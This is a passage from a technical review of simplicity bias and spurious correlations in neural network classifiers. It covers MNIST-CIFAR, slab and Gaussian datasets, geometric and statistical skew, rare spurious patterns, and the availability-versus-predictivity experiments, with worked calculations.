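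Four large convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, relied on the digits alone. Their AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were randomized and stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were randomized. This held for three choices of digits and objects. Yet the photographs were also predictive, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from almost zero to more than 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

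A later replication found the same basic result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) measured 48.05% accuracy with random digits and 99.85% with random photographs. The paper's proposed regularisation method barely changed these figures.

The interpretation is less certain than for the slabs, because nobody has counted the linear pieces that either half needs. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, use the same kind of count and note that it is limited to inputs with few dimensions. Digits are very plausibly simpler than photographs, but this is a judgement rather than a parameter of the dataset. Networks also reach different accuracies with the two halves, nearly 100% with the digits and 95.4% with the photographs, so a network that uses only the digits loses very little accuracy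 on the ordinary test.

### Networks that do use the photographs

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR, and they came to depend heavily on the photographs. These networks were trained differently from those in the earlier result, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network in repeated rounds. The first round was ordinary training for up to 2,000 passes through the data. After each round, he found the three input directions to which each layer's weight matrix responded most strongly. He then restarted from new random weights and blocked all the directions collected so far, which forced the next network to use different ones.

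He measured reliance by replacing the digit in every test image with one from the other class and keeping the label, instead of randomising the digits. In this conflict test, a network that relies only on digits has a 100% error rate, compared with 50% under randomisation. Both error rates indicate the same reliance on digits.

After the early rounds, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% errors and swapping the photographs changed nothing, as Shah and colleagues would predict. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 60% errors, so the network's prediction now followed the photograph in most conflicts. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell. By then the method had blocked all but the finest details of the digits, and Yunis concludes that the network used the photographs because it had lost this signal. These results support the original finding, since the network used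 the photographs only when it could hardly recognise the digits. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not lead the network to use the photographs.

Yunis also trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the activations in the middle layers. With five networks from early rounds, the classifier was right 65.1% of the time, well above chance. Swapping the photographs did not affect those networks' answers, so the information could be decoded from their activations even though they did not rely on it. The information may not have come from training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode features from untrained networks, and Yunis gives no figure for untrained networks here.

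Networks from late rounds had an accuracy of 69.3%, which Yunis presents as evidence that they had learned more about the photographs. But this figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, almost as large as the difference. The swap test is much better evidence for that claim.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that simplicity bias occurs in a stripped-down case. The first feature equals the label, so x₁ = y. The second is a 3-slab reduced to points: x₂ is 0 when y = −1 and either −1 or +1, at random, when y = +1. The other d − 2 inputs are Gaussian noise. The network is

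f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

with k hidden units. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the input weights wⱼ, which start very close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which becomes exactly zero once an example is on the right side by a score of at least 1.

The theorem states that, with high probability, a fixed number of gradient steps brings the test error close to zero. At that point, the weights on x₁ have a size of about 2/√k, while those on x₂ are smaller by a factor of roughly √d and have barely moved from their starting values. The proof works as follows:

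1. At first all outputs are near zero, so every example has a positive loss and contributes to the gradient.
2. The contributions through x₁ all agree, because x₁ always has the sign of the label. With step size η, each step changes a unit's weight on x₁ by about ηvⱼ/2.
3. The contributions through x₂ almost cancel, because half of the positive examples have x₂ = +1 and half have x₂ = −1. What remains depends on the tiny weight already there.
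4. The score y·f(x) grows by about η/4 per step. After roughly 4/η steps it reaches 1 on the training examples, the loss vanishes, and learning stops before the weights on x₂ have had time to grow.

So the network ignores the slab because the linear feature removes the error signal needed to learn the slab. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, trainable output weights, blocks with more than three slabs, or losses such as cross-entropy whose gradient never reaches zero. Its proof also requires an enormous input dimension: with a step size of 1, d must exceed e^12,000. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism, but the evidence that this mechanism matters at 50 dimensions has to come from the experiments.

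Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. It covers any dataset whose features are independent given the label, provided that exactly one feature separates the labels linearly and at least one other can separate them nonlinearly. If training an infinitely wide network with cross-entropy converges, the final network's output depends only on the linear feature, no matter how many other features could also separate the labels. The proof also requires the linear feature's gap to be wide compared with the spacing of the slabs, a condition the default LMS datasets do not meet.

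The two theorems explain the same behaviour differently. In the first, training stops before the network learns to use the slab. In the second, the slab would play no part however long training continued, because the network approaches the solution with the largest margin. Shah and colleagues describe reliance on one feature as a sacrifice of margin, but they measure margin as distance in the input space. Morwani and colleagues measure it as the size of the output that a network achieves with a fixed total weight, and a straight boundary needs little weight to produce a large output.

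Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in photographs. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 outputs of a pretrained ResNet-50 and searched for a few directions in those outputs that determined the network's answer. On Waterbirds, they found three such directions. Accuracy was 91.9% before they randomised anything, 91.5% after they randomised everything except those three directions, and 62.5% after they randomised only those three. But the directions are not labelled as bird or background, so the result does not show which of the two the network used.

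Networks may also learn simple solutions for a reason that does not depend on gradient descent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that Chiang and colleagues found that the simple solution occupies about a million times more volume than the complex one on an example from Shah and colleagues. If volume is the reason, even choosing at random among the networks that fit the data would almost always yield a simple one.

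### How extreme the bias is

Shah and colleagues call the bias extreme because the networks ignore the complex features completely. That description seems fair for networks trained from random weights on data with one fully predictive simple feature, since the result held across many variations.

The initial weights can weaken the bias. In one experiment, a network was first trained on 7-slab features alone, then trained further after a linear feature replaced a slab it did not use. The network kept using its slabs and added some reliance on the linear feature. When the pretrained weights were mixed with random ones, at least half random, the network stopped using the slabs entirely. Sabanayagam and colleagues found a related effect on simple two-dimensional data, where networks that had first fitted random labels usually ended with much more complex boundaries than networks trained normally.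 The bias therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the initial weights, and a pretrained network may not show it in the same form.

The choice of optimiser may also matter when the simple feature is imperfect. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matches the label in only 95% of cases and the photograph always does. It compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used for most of the results above, with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. On a test set where the two halves disagree as often as they agree, Adam had higher worst-group accuracy, which the paper attributes to its learning a richer set of features. Shah and colleagues had found no benefit from Adam on LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), but their long search on noisy LMS-7 covered only SGD, so a different optimiser might have exceeded 95% there.

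## Datasets that set dimension, noise and group size

On noisy LMS-7, networks memorised most of the roughly 2,000 training examples that their preferred feature misclassified. To memorise an example, a network needs a detail that distinguishes it from the others. Photographs contain too many such details to remove them all. In the datasets below, researchers control how much of this detail each example has, how noisy the features are, and how many examples contradict the spurious feature.

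### Gaussian data with room for memorising

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, asked why a model with far more parameters than it needs to fit its training data can do worse on minority groups even as its average accuracy improves. Each of their examples has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either −1 or +1. The two agree in a share p_maj of the training examples (the majority) and disagree in the rest (the minority). The input has three parts:

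- x_core ~ N(y, σ²_core)
- x_spu ~ N(a, σ²_spu)
- x_noise ~ N(0, (σ²_noise/N)·I), a list of N independent numbers

N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The third part carries no information about y or a. Dividing its variance by N keeps its length at about σ_noise, so adding dimensions makes the examples easier to tell apart without making the noise stronger.

Their simulations of model size use a version without separate noise coordinates. It has 100 core coordinates, each with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The model passes these 200 numbers through m fixed random units and trains only a linear layer on top, so m sets its size. The average of the core coordinates has a variance of 1, while the average of the spurious coordinates reveals the spurious attribute a almost perfectly.

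### Why memorising favours the spurious feature

Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority, and the core value has a variance of 1. A rule that uses only the core feature gets 15.9% of them wrong, or about 476, while one that uses only the spurious feature gets just the 300 minority examples wrong. A model that fits the training data perfectly must memorise the examples its rule gets wrong, so it has fewer to memorise if it uses the spurious rule.

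With enough dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a model can correct its prediction on one example by adding weight along that example's noise vector, with almost no effect on the others. Each correction increases the sum of the squared weights, and gradient descent on the usual losses tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest such sum. This favours using the spurious rule and correcting 300 examples. The corrections don't help on new examples, which have different noise, so the model's predictions there depend only on the spurious rule.

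The same count shows why the relative noise matters. If the core variance is 0.25, the core rule gets only about 68 examples wrong and becomes the cheaper choice. If it is 4, the core rule gets about 926 wrong. (The count is a simplification, because the model must also correct examples that are right by too small a margin.)

A small model cannot memorise, but standard training would still lead it to use the spurious feature, which is right 90% of the time, while the core feature is right 84% of the time. Relying on the spurious feature can also help accuracy on similar data. For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss on the training distribution. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore weighted the examples so that every group counted equally. Under these weights, the spurious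 feature is right only half the time, and a small model learns the core feature. The weights have little influence on a model that can fit every example, because it can bring the loss on each one close to zero regardless of the weights.

### What happened as size, majority share and noise changed

In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%. The error then rose with model size and levelled off near 55%, which is worse than guessing. Extra size did more harm when the majority share was higher or the core feature was noisier relative to the spurious one. When either the majority share or this relative noise was low enough, larger models no longer did worse.

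Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also proved a version of this result for the data with explicit noise dimensions. With enough of these dimensions, the smallest-weight perfect fit has a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Without any, weighted training on unlimited data can achieve an error below 1/4. The proof compares how large the weights must be to fit the data using each feature. This size grows with the number of minority examples for the spurious feature and with the total number of examples for the core feature. The proof assumes a majority share well over 99%, so the evidence for less extreme data comes from the simulations.

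If the memorisation account is right, discarding majority examples should also help large models, even though it leaves them less data. If the designer cuts the 2,700 majority examples above to 300, the core rule misclassifies about 95 of the remaining 600 examples, while the spurious rule still misclassifies 300. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this subsampling gave large models low minority error, whereas giving minority examples more weight did not. This is good evidence for the memorisation account, because subsampling would have hurt the models if their problem were a general shortage of data.

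The harmful effect of size is specific to training with group weights, so larger models do not always rely more on spurious features. Under standard training, worst-group error in this study was high at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language networks under standard training and found that greater size did not increase worst-group error. For pretrained networks on Waterbirds, going from 18 to 152 layers reduced it by about 18%. For networks trained from random weights, size made little difference.

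### Taking the noise dimensions away

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested the role of memorisation under standard training. They adapted the Gaussian dataset so that the core feature always predicts the label and the spurious feature predicts it 90% of the time. They also scaled up the spurious feature by a factor of γ = 5 to make it faster to learn.

Without noise dimensions, the model first learned the spurious feature, which classified the majority correctly. Its remaining errors on the minority then led it to learn the core feature, and it became accurate on new examples from both groups. With noise dimensions, it began the same way but memorised the minority, which left no errors from which to learn the core feature. The correlation was the same in both cases, so this comparison, which is impossible with photographs, shows that the correlation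 was not enough to cause the failure.

Memorising the minority examples can take a smaller sum of squared weights than using a perfect core feature. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, and 1,000 noise dimensions with a variance of 1 each. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1, which gives a sum of squares of 1. The enlarged spurious feature needs a weight of only 0.2, which contributes 0.04. Correcting one minority example means raising its score from −1 to +1, which contributes about 4/1,000. Using the spurious feature and memorising the minority therefore gives a total of about 0.04 + 100 × 0.004 = 0.44, less than half the sum for the core feature. Unlike in the earlier dataset, the noise vectors here get longer as dimensions are added, so memorising needs smaller weights.

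Bayat and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the predictions on new examples approach y in the first case and a in the second. Perfect accuracy on y also requires negligible noise in the core feature, which the theorem does not list as a condition. In deep networks, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affects accuracy on minority training examples but not on the majority. This is consistent with such networks storing the minority examples separately, but it does not show that they would otherwise have learned the core feature.

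### Tasks that should be easy

Noise in the core feature, or a difference in scale, gives a model an obvious reason to use the spurious feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for failures that remain when a task gives no such reason. They imposed five conditions, each of which excludes a known cause of failure:

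| Condition | Cause of failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core feature fully determines the label | The spurious feature adds information that a noisy core feature lacks |
| The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing | Test examples are harder, such as partly hidden animals |
| Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent | The two features have a relationship that holds only in training |
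| The spurious feature takes only two values in training | Many weak cues add up to a nearly perfect one |
| The core and spurious features occupy separate inputs | One input mixes the two |

The simplest dataset that meets these conditions has a core value x₁ = y and a spurious value x₂ that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The four possible points form a rectangle, so for every p below 1, the linear classifier with the largest margin has the boundary x₁ = 0 and does not use x₂. Correlation alone therefore does not make this classifier use the spurious feature.

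But the same kind of classifier failed on a slightly more realistic task that also meets the conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues trained it to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using thousands of random features computed from each MNIST image plus one spurious input. As they raised the correlation between this input and the label from zero to perfect in the training set, accuracy fell steadily on a test set where the correlation was reversed. They traced the failures of linear classifiers on easy tasks to two properties of the training set, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

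### Geometric skew

Large groups are more likely than small ones to contain rare, difficult examples close to the boundary. A classifier that uses only the core feature therefore needs larger weights to separate the whole training set with a given margin than to separate the minority alone. Geometric skew is the gap between these two weight sizes. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how the weights grow with the number of examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they did not prove why they grow.

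In a small example, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the core value and x₂ is the spurious value, either −1 or +1. Every training example must score at least 1 in the direction of its correct label. The closest majority examples have a core value of 0.5 in the direction of their label, and the closest minority examples have a core value of 2 in that direction.

- With the core feature alone, the majority requires 0.5w₁ ≥ 1, so w₁ = 2 and the weight vector has length 2.
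- With both features, the requirements are 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, with length 1.

The second classifier has twice the margin, so maximising the margin selects it. But if the spurious feature of a difficult majority example flips, its score drops from 1 to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong. It also fails on any other example with a core value below 0.75 and a contradictory spurious feature.

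Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the spurious weight is roughly between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the weight size needed for the minority divided by the size needed for the whole set. In the example, r is 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, a wide range around the actual weight of 0.6. The bounds are more useful when r is near 0 or 1. The spurious weight is at least about 0.8 when r is 0.01, and close to zero when r is close to 1.

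The same reasoning applies to some failures without an obvious spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most images of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, then tested a ResNet on green images only. Accuracy fell by at least about 20%. They attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the images would not notice.

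### Statistical skew

Statistical skew is the imbalance between the number of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and the number where it disagrees. It can affect a network even when the geometry of the data favours the core feature, because gradient descent takes a very long time to reach the solution with the largest margin.

The four-point dataset shows this clearly, since its equations have an exact solution. Under the exponential loss, exp(−y·score), with both weights starting at zero and very small steps, the weights after training time t are

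w₁ = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w₂ = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With p = 0.9, the weights develop as follows:

| Training time | Core weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The classifier acquires its spurious weight early, when every example has a similar loss and 90% of them push w₂ upwards. The weight then settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. After that, it becomes less important only because w₁ keeps growing, and w₁ grows more slowly as the loss shrinks. The ratio w₂/w₁ would not reach 0.01 until t was around 10⁴⁸. Nagarajan and colleagues proved more generally that, without geometric skew, the ratio declines in proportion to 1/ln t, with a factor that increases with p and is zero at p = 0.5.

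The model in this small example relies on the spurious feature, but reversing that feature causes no errors because w₁ is always larger than w₂. At t = 10,000, the reversed feature would have to be about eight times as large as in training to change a prediction. Statistical skew therefore causes more errors when the spurious feature becomes stronger at test time or when other examples lie closer to the boundary.

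Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew in neural networks by making two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating points doesn't move them, so the geometry stayed the same. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. Only 5,000 of the 455,000 images in the CIFAR-10 version were distinct, so overall accuracy was low, but the comparison between the two training sets is still fair.

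Nagarajan and colleagues also show that linear models on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. They do not claim this for deep networks on harder tasks. A follow-up, *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, interprets existing remedies as ways to correct the two skews and finds that the group labels in standard image benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations.

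### How much these effects matter depends on the task

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) varied several of these factors together, using points in a plane and fully connected networks with two to four layers. The core and spurious labels were correlated in part of each training set and independent in the rest.

When the groups formed four well-separated circles, standard training was robust until about 99% of the data carried the correlation. Even then, accuracy fell by only around 1% when the correlation disappeared. Stretching the circles into ellipses had a similarly small effect. These small effects limit the practical importance of the two skews but do not contradict the theory, because a classifier can give the spurious feature some weight without misclassifying points far from the boundary.

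The effect of model size depended on why the core feature was hard to use. On the WINDMILL dataset, where the core feature was fully predictive but had a complicated boundary, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature. When the circles overlapped, so that the core feature could not predict the label perfectly, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, especially when few examples broke the correlation. The second result fits the memorisation account, in which noise in the core feature makes large models worse, but the support is weak because accuracy dropped by only about 1.5% to 3%. The WINDMILL result also came from a modified training procedure that kept correlated and independent examples in separate batches.

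### How few examples are enough

In the datasets so far, the spurious feature appears in every example, and exceptions to its correlation with the label are rare. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) made the spurious feature rare. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random pixels, to a few training images of one class. The pattern never contradicts the label in the training data, but it can help classify only those few images.

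They then added the pattern to test images and measured the share whose predicted probability of the marked class rose by more than 0.1, the threshold for these ten-class datasets. For a strong random pattern covering the whole image, this share rose significantly with one to three marked examples among 50,000 or 60,000. The result held for two choices of marked class in each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion, which contains clothing images). Patterns spread over many pixels were generally easier to learn than small, local ones.

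Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 97.6% to 98.3% across all the MNIST networks, so a standard evaluation would not reveal the problem. Strong patterns reduced accuracy even in networks that had never seen them, so part of the loss on test images with the pattern is not due to the correlation. Accuracy on these images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked examples.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri also tested the effect with natural features. They removed every NICO++ training photograph with a given context, such as autumn, then added back a few from a single object class. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make a pretrained ResNet-50 assign other objects in that context to that class significantly more often. Natural features can therefore produce the effect, but less consistently than an artificial pattern does.

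A linear model with Gaussian noise explains why so few examples can be enough. Let q be the share of marked examples and R the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the noise in its direction. When q is small, the pattern's effect on the output of a least-squares fit is roughly proportional to qR/(1 + qR). If R is 10,000, one marked example in 10,000 produces half the maximum effect, and further examples add less and less. If R is 10, the same share has almost no effect. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri also found a sharp change just above q = 0 when R is large.

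They also report that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily, which they say conflicts with the result of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. In the Gaussian data, a large model does worse because it can memorise examples that contradict the spurious feature, whereas here no training example contradicts it.

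## Datasets that separate how predictive a feature is from how easy it is to extract

In the Gaussian data of Bayat and colleagues, the spurious feature was five times larger than the core feature, which made it faster to learn. Hermann and colleagues designed a dataset that allows such adjustments, with one setting for how often each feature matches the label and separate settings for how easily a network can extract it. Slab datasets also vary difficulty, but only in whole steps, whereas scale can vary continuously.

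### The generator

Each example has a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: a spurious value z_s and a core value z_c. Given the label, the program draws the pair from a normal distribution:

(z_s, z_c) ~ N( (yμ_s, yμ_c), [[1, σ], [σ, 1]] )

Both values have a variance of 1, and σ is their correlation among examples with the same label. The best rule that uses one value alone is to follow its sign. The sign matches the label with probability ρ, the feature's predictivity, which depends only on the mean:

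ρ = ½[1 + erf(μ/√2)], or μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

Here erf is the error function, which is used to compute normal probabilities. A predictivity of 85% requires a mean of about 1.036, and 90% requires about 1.282.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. The program turns each into a vector of 100 numbers and adds the two vectors to make the input x. It has two settings for availability:

- Amplification, α, is a scale factor. The vector for feature i is e_i = α_i·w_i·z_i, where w_i is a random direction of length 1. Amplification also covers repetition. Copying a value into k inputs makes its vector √k times as long, so an amplification of 64 corresponds to 4,096 copies.
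- Nesting, η, is a number of layers. The program passes e_i through a random network with η layers of tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1). A model then has to undo these layers to recover z_i.

Amplifying a feature doesn't affect its predictivity, because multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Only the ratio α_s/α_c matters in the experiments, and Hermann and colleagues always make the spurious feature more available.

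### How much reliance is optimal

For this distribution, the best possible classifier is linear in the two hidden values. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method, gives its weights:

w_s ∝ μ_s − σμ_c and w_c ∝ μ_c − σμ_s

Suppose the spurious feature has a predictivity of 85%, the core feature 90%, and their correlation is 0.6. The optimal weights on the spurious and core values are then proportional to 1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282 = 0.267 and 1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036 = 0.660, so the spurious value gets about 0.41 times the weight of the core value. If z_s is 1.5 and z_c is −0.5, the weighted sum is 0.41 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.11, so the best guess is +1, although the core value alone would give −1. Using both values raises accuracy from 90% to about 90.7%.

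The spurious value is useful because it carries some information that the core value lacks. This would be true without any correlation, and a positive correlation in fact reduces the optimal weight, since the two values then share more of their noise. The same formulas give the following weights when the core predictivity is 90%:

| Spurious predictivity | Mean μ_s | Optimal w_s/w_c, correlation 0 | Optimal w_s/w_c, correlation 0.6 |
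|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.253 | 0.20 | −0.46 |
| 70% | 0.524 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 85% | 1.036 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights are negative because a weak feature that shares noise with a strong one is most useful for estimating that noise and subtracting it.

To measure what a trained model does, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 probe inputs that cover a 30-by-30 grid of (z_s, z_c) values and record each prediction ŷ. They then calculate a reliance score:

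reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

With predictions coded as 0 and 1, a model's score is +1 if it follows only the spurious feature, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. The shortcut bias is the model's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

In the worked case, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67. A model that gave both features equal influence on the grid would score 0 and have a shortcut bias of 0.67, and one that used only the spurious feature would have a bias of 1.67. (The paper gives the range of the bias as −1 to +1, but the difference between two such scores can be as large as 2.) A positive bias means that a model uses the spurious feature more than the optimal classifier does. The model may still use the core feature more than the spurious one, unless both features are equally predictive, in which case the optimal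 score is 0 and a positive bias does mean that the model prefers the spurious feature.

### What happened when availability changed

The vector experiments used 3,200 training examples, a core predictivity of 90% and a correlation of 0.6. The default model was a fully connected network with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, trained for 100 passes through the data to minimize squared error. Results are averages over 10 runs.

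When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues plot one example network, which had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern was similar with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

Here, unlike in Colored MNIST, the core feature predicts the training labels better than the spurious feature does, so the test measures only reliance on the spurious feature beyond what its predictiveness justifies. The result resembles the one on noisy slab data, except that the core feature is also noisy, so a network loses less by neglecting it.

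Two further experiments varied the network. The bias increased with depth when the amplification ratio was 64 and the spurious feature's predictivity was 85%. In networks with two hidden layers, equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, the bias was larger for ReLU and tanh units than for linear units, which only compute weighted sums. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks of the same size were relatively unbiased.

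A linear classifier can cancel amplification exactly. If the core value is 64 times smaller, a weight 64 times larger compensates, so the best linear fit makes the same predictions at every ratio. Training may still take longer to reach that fit, because the gradient for that weight is smaller. Every network in these experiments was trained for the same number of updates (about 5,000), so the results do not show how much of the bias in deep networks would disappear with longer training.

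The nesting experiment gave both features the same amplification and varied the number of random layers around the core feature, along with the predictivity of the spurious feature. Over three runs, networks were biased toward the spurious feature, which had no extra layers. This evidence is less clean than the evidence for amplification because the random layers multiply their inputs by 100 before applying tanh, so with more than one layer most values are very close to −1 or +1. Nesting then probably removes much of the information about the size of z_c, as well as making it harder to extract. The optimal classifier used the original values of z_c, so part of the measured bias could come from this lost information.

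### Object size as availability

Hermann and colleagues also encoded the two hidden values in images. Each 224 × 224 image contains a circle and a square in random, non-overlapping positions. The circle's colour shows the spurious value and the square's colour the core value. The square covers 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and the circle covers one to five times as many. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images from random weights.

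When both features were 90% predictive, the shortcut bias increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even if it was less predictive. Wolff and Wolff (2022) had found that image classifiers tend to follow the larger of two objects with opposing labels. The new experiment has a known optimum, so it can also show that this preference is excessive.

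The circle always carried the spurious feature, so a preference for circles could add to the bias at every size, but it would not explain why the bias grows with the circle's size. It is less clear that size acts through amplification. The paper treats quadrupling the area as an amplification of 4, but its own vector formula gives an amplification of 2 for four times as many copies of a value. A larger object may also be easier to find, which matters because the positions are random.

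If size has the same effect in photographs, it could help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of an image than the object does.

### The paper's tests on photographs

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 Waterbirds images. They set the bird's predictivity to 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. If the two features' errors are independent, such a classifier would follow the bird in every conflict until the background's predictivity exceeded 99%.

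A second test used CelebA, with "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the spurious one, and gave a similar result. This result is harder to interpret because "attractive" is an annotator's opinion, and nobody knows the best accuracy a classifier could achieve in predicting it from the image.

Because predictivity does not explain the networks' behaviour, the paper concludes that the background is more available than the bird. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers set availability and observed reliance, whereas here they infer availability from the reliance that remains unexplained. Anything else that makes birds hard to learn, including the small number of training images, would look the same as low availability.

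They therefore also changed the images directly, which is a better test. They used the bird masks to alter backgrounds in six ways and ran at least 500 training runs for each:

- enlarging or shrinking the bird, from 5% to 95%
- dividing the image into a 3 × 3 grid with the bird in the centre and removing one to eight background cells
- making the background grey
- blurring it by removing fine detail
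- adding uniform noise
- adding Perlin noise, which has smooth, cloud-like structure

Networks classified more conflicting images by the bird when the bird was larger or when the background was grey, blurred, noisy or partly missing. Bell and colleagues' later experiments with noisy and grey backgrounds are consistent with this. Enlarging the bird also covers more of the background, but the grid test produced the same result without changing the bird.

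The background manipulations also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with only its final layer retrained, though pretraining reduced the problem overall. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions agreed with the accuracy results. The influential pixels were concentrated on the bird in networks trained on birds at 80% size, and mainly on the background in those trained on birds at 40% size.

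These manipulations can change a feature's predictivity as well as its availability. Heavy noise or a missing cell can destroy the information that distinguishes water from land. The background's label might then still be 95% predictive, while its visible pixels are less so. Amplifying a feature in the vector data cannot change its predictivity.

### The kernel argument

To explain why nonlinear networks are biased and linear ones are not, Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a theory of very wide networks. The argument runs as follows:

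1. As a network with two layers becomes very wide, training it becomes approximately equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and the network predicts an output from the input's similarity to the training examples.
2. Every kernel has eigenfunctions, which are the basic patterns from which it builds its predictions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the kernel responds to that pattern.
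3. The paper assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together (small covariance). The data then reduce to two points, +m and −m, where m = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications.
4. With linear units, the kernel is the ordinary dot product. It has one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, φ(x) = ⟨m, x⟩/‖m‖².
5. With ReLU units, the kernel also depends on the angle between two inputs. The paper replaces part of its formula with a quadratic approximation, 0.265(1 + u)², where u is the cosine of that angle. This kernel has two eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues. One is the linear function from step 4, and the other takes the same value at x and −x.
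6. The researchers then rescale one feature of m, recalculate how much of each eigenfunction the prediction contains, and measure the alignment between the old and new prediction functions. An alignment of 1 means that they have the same shape.

In the linear case, rescaling can only multiply the single eigenfunction by a constant. The alignment stays at 1 for either feature, so the network is equally insensitive to both. In the ReLU case, rescaling changes the mixture of the two eigenfunctions, and the alignment responds more to one feature than to the other. The difference in sensitivity has the sign of

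a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. In the worked case, the network is more sensitive to the spurious feature when that feature's amplification is more than 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, times the core feature's.

The formula gives a clear trade-off between predictivity and availability, but the bias it implies is extremely small near the starting point. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative of the alignment. For two features with equal products, the eigenfunctions in step 5 imply that enlarging one by 10% lowers the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion. The experiments used ratios of up to 64, far outside this range, so the theorem supports the direction of the observed bias but does not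 predict its strength.

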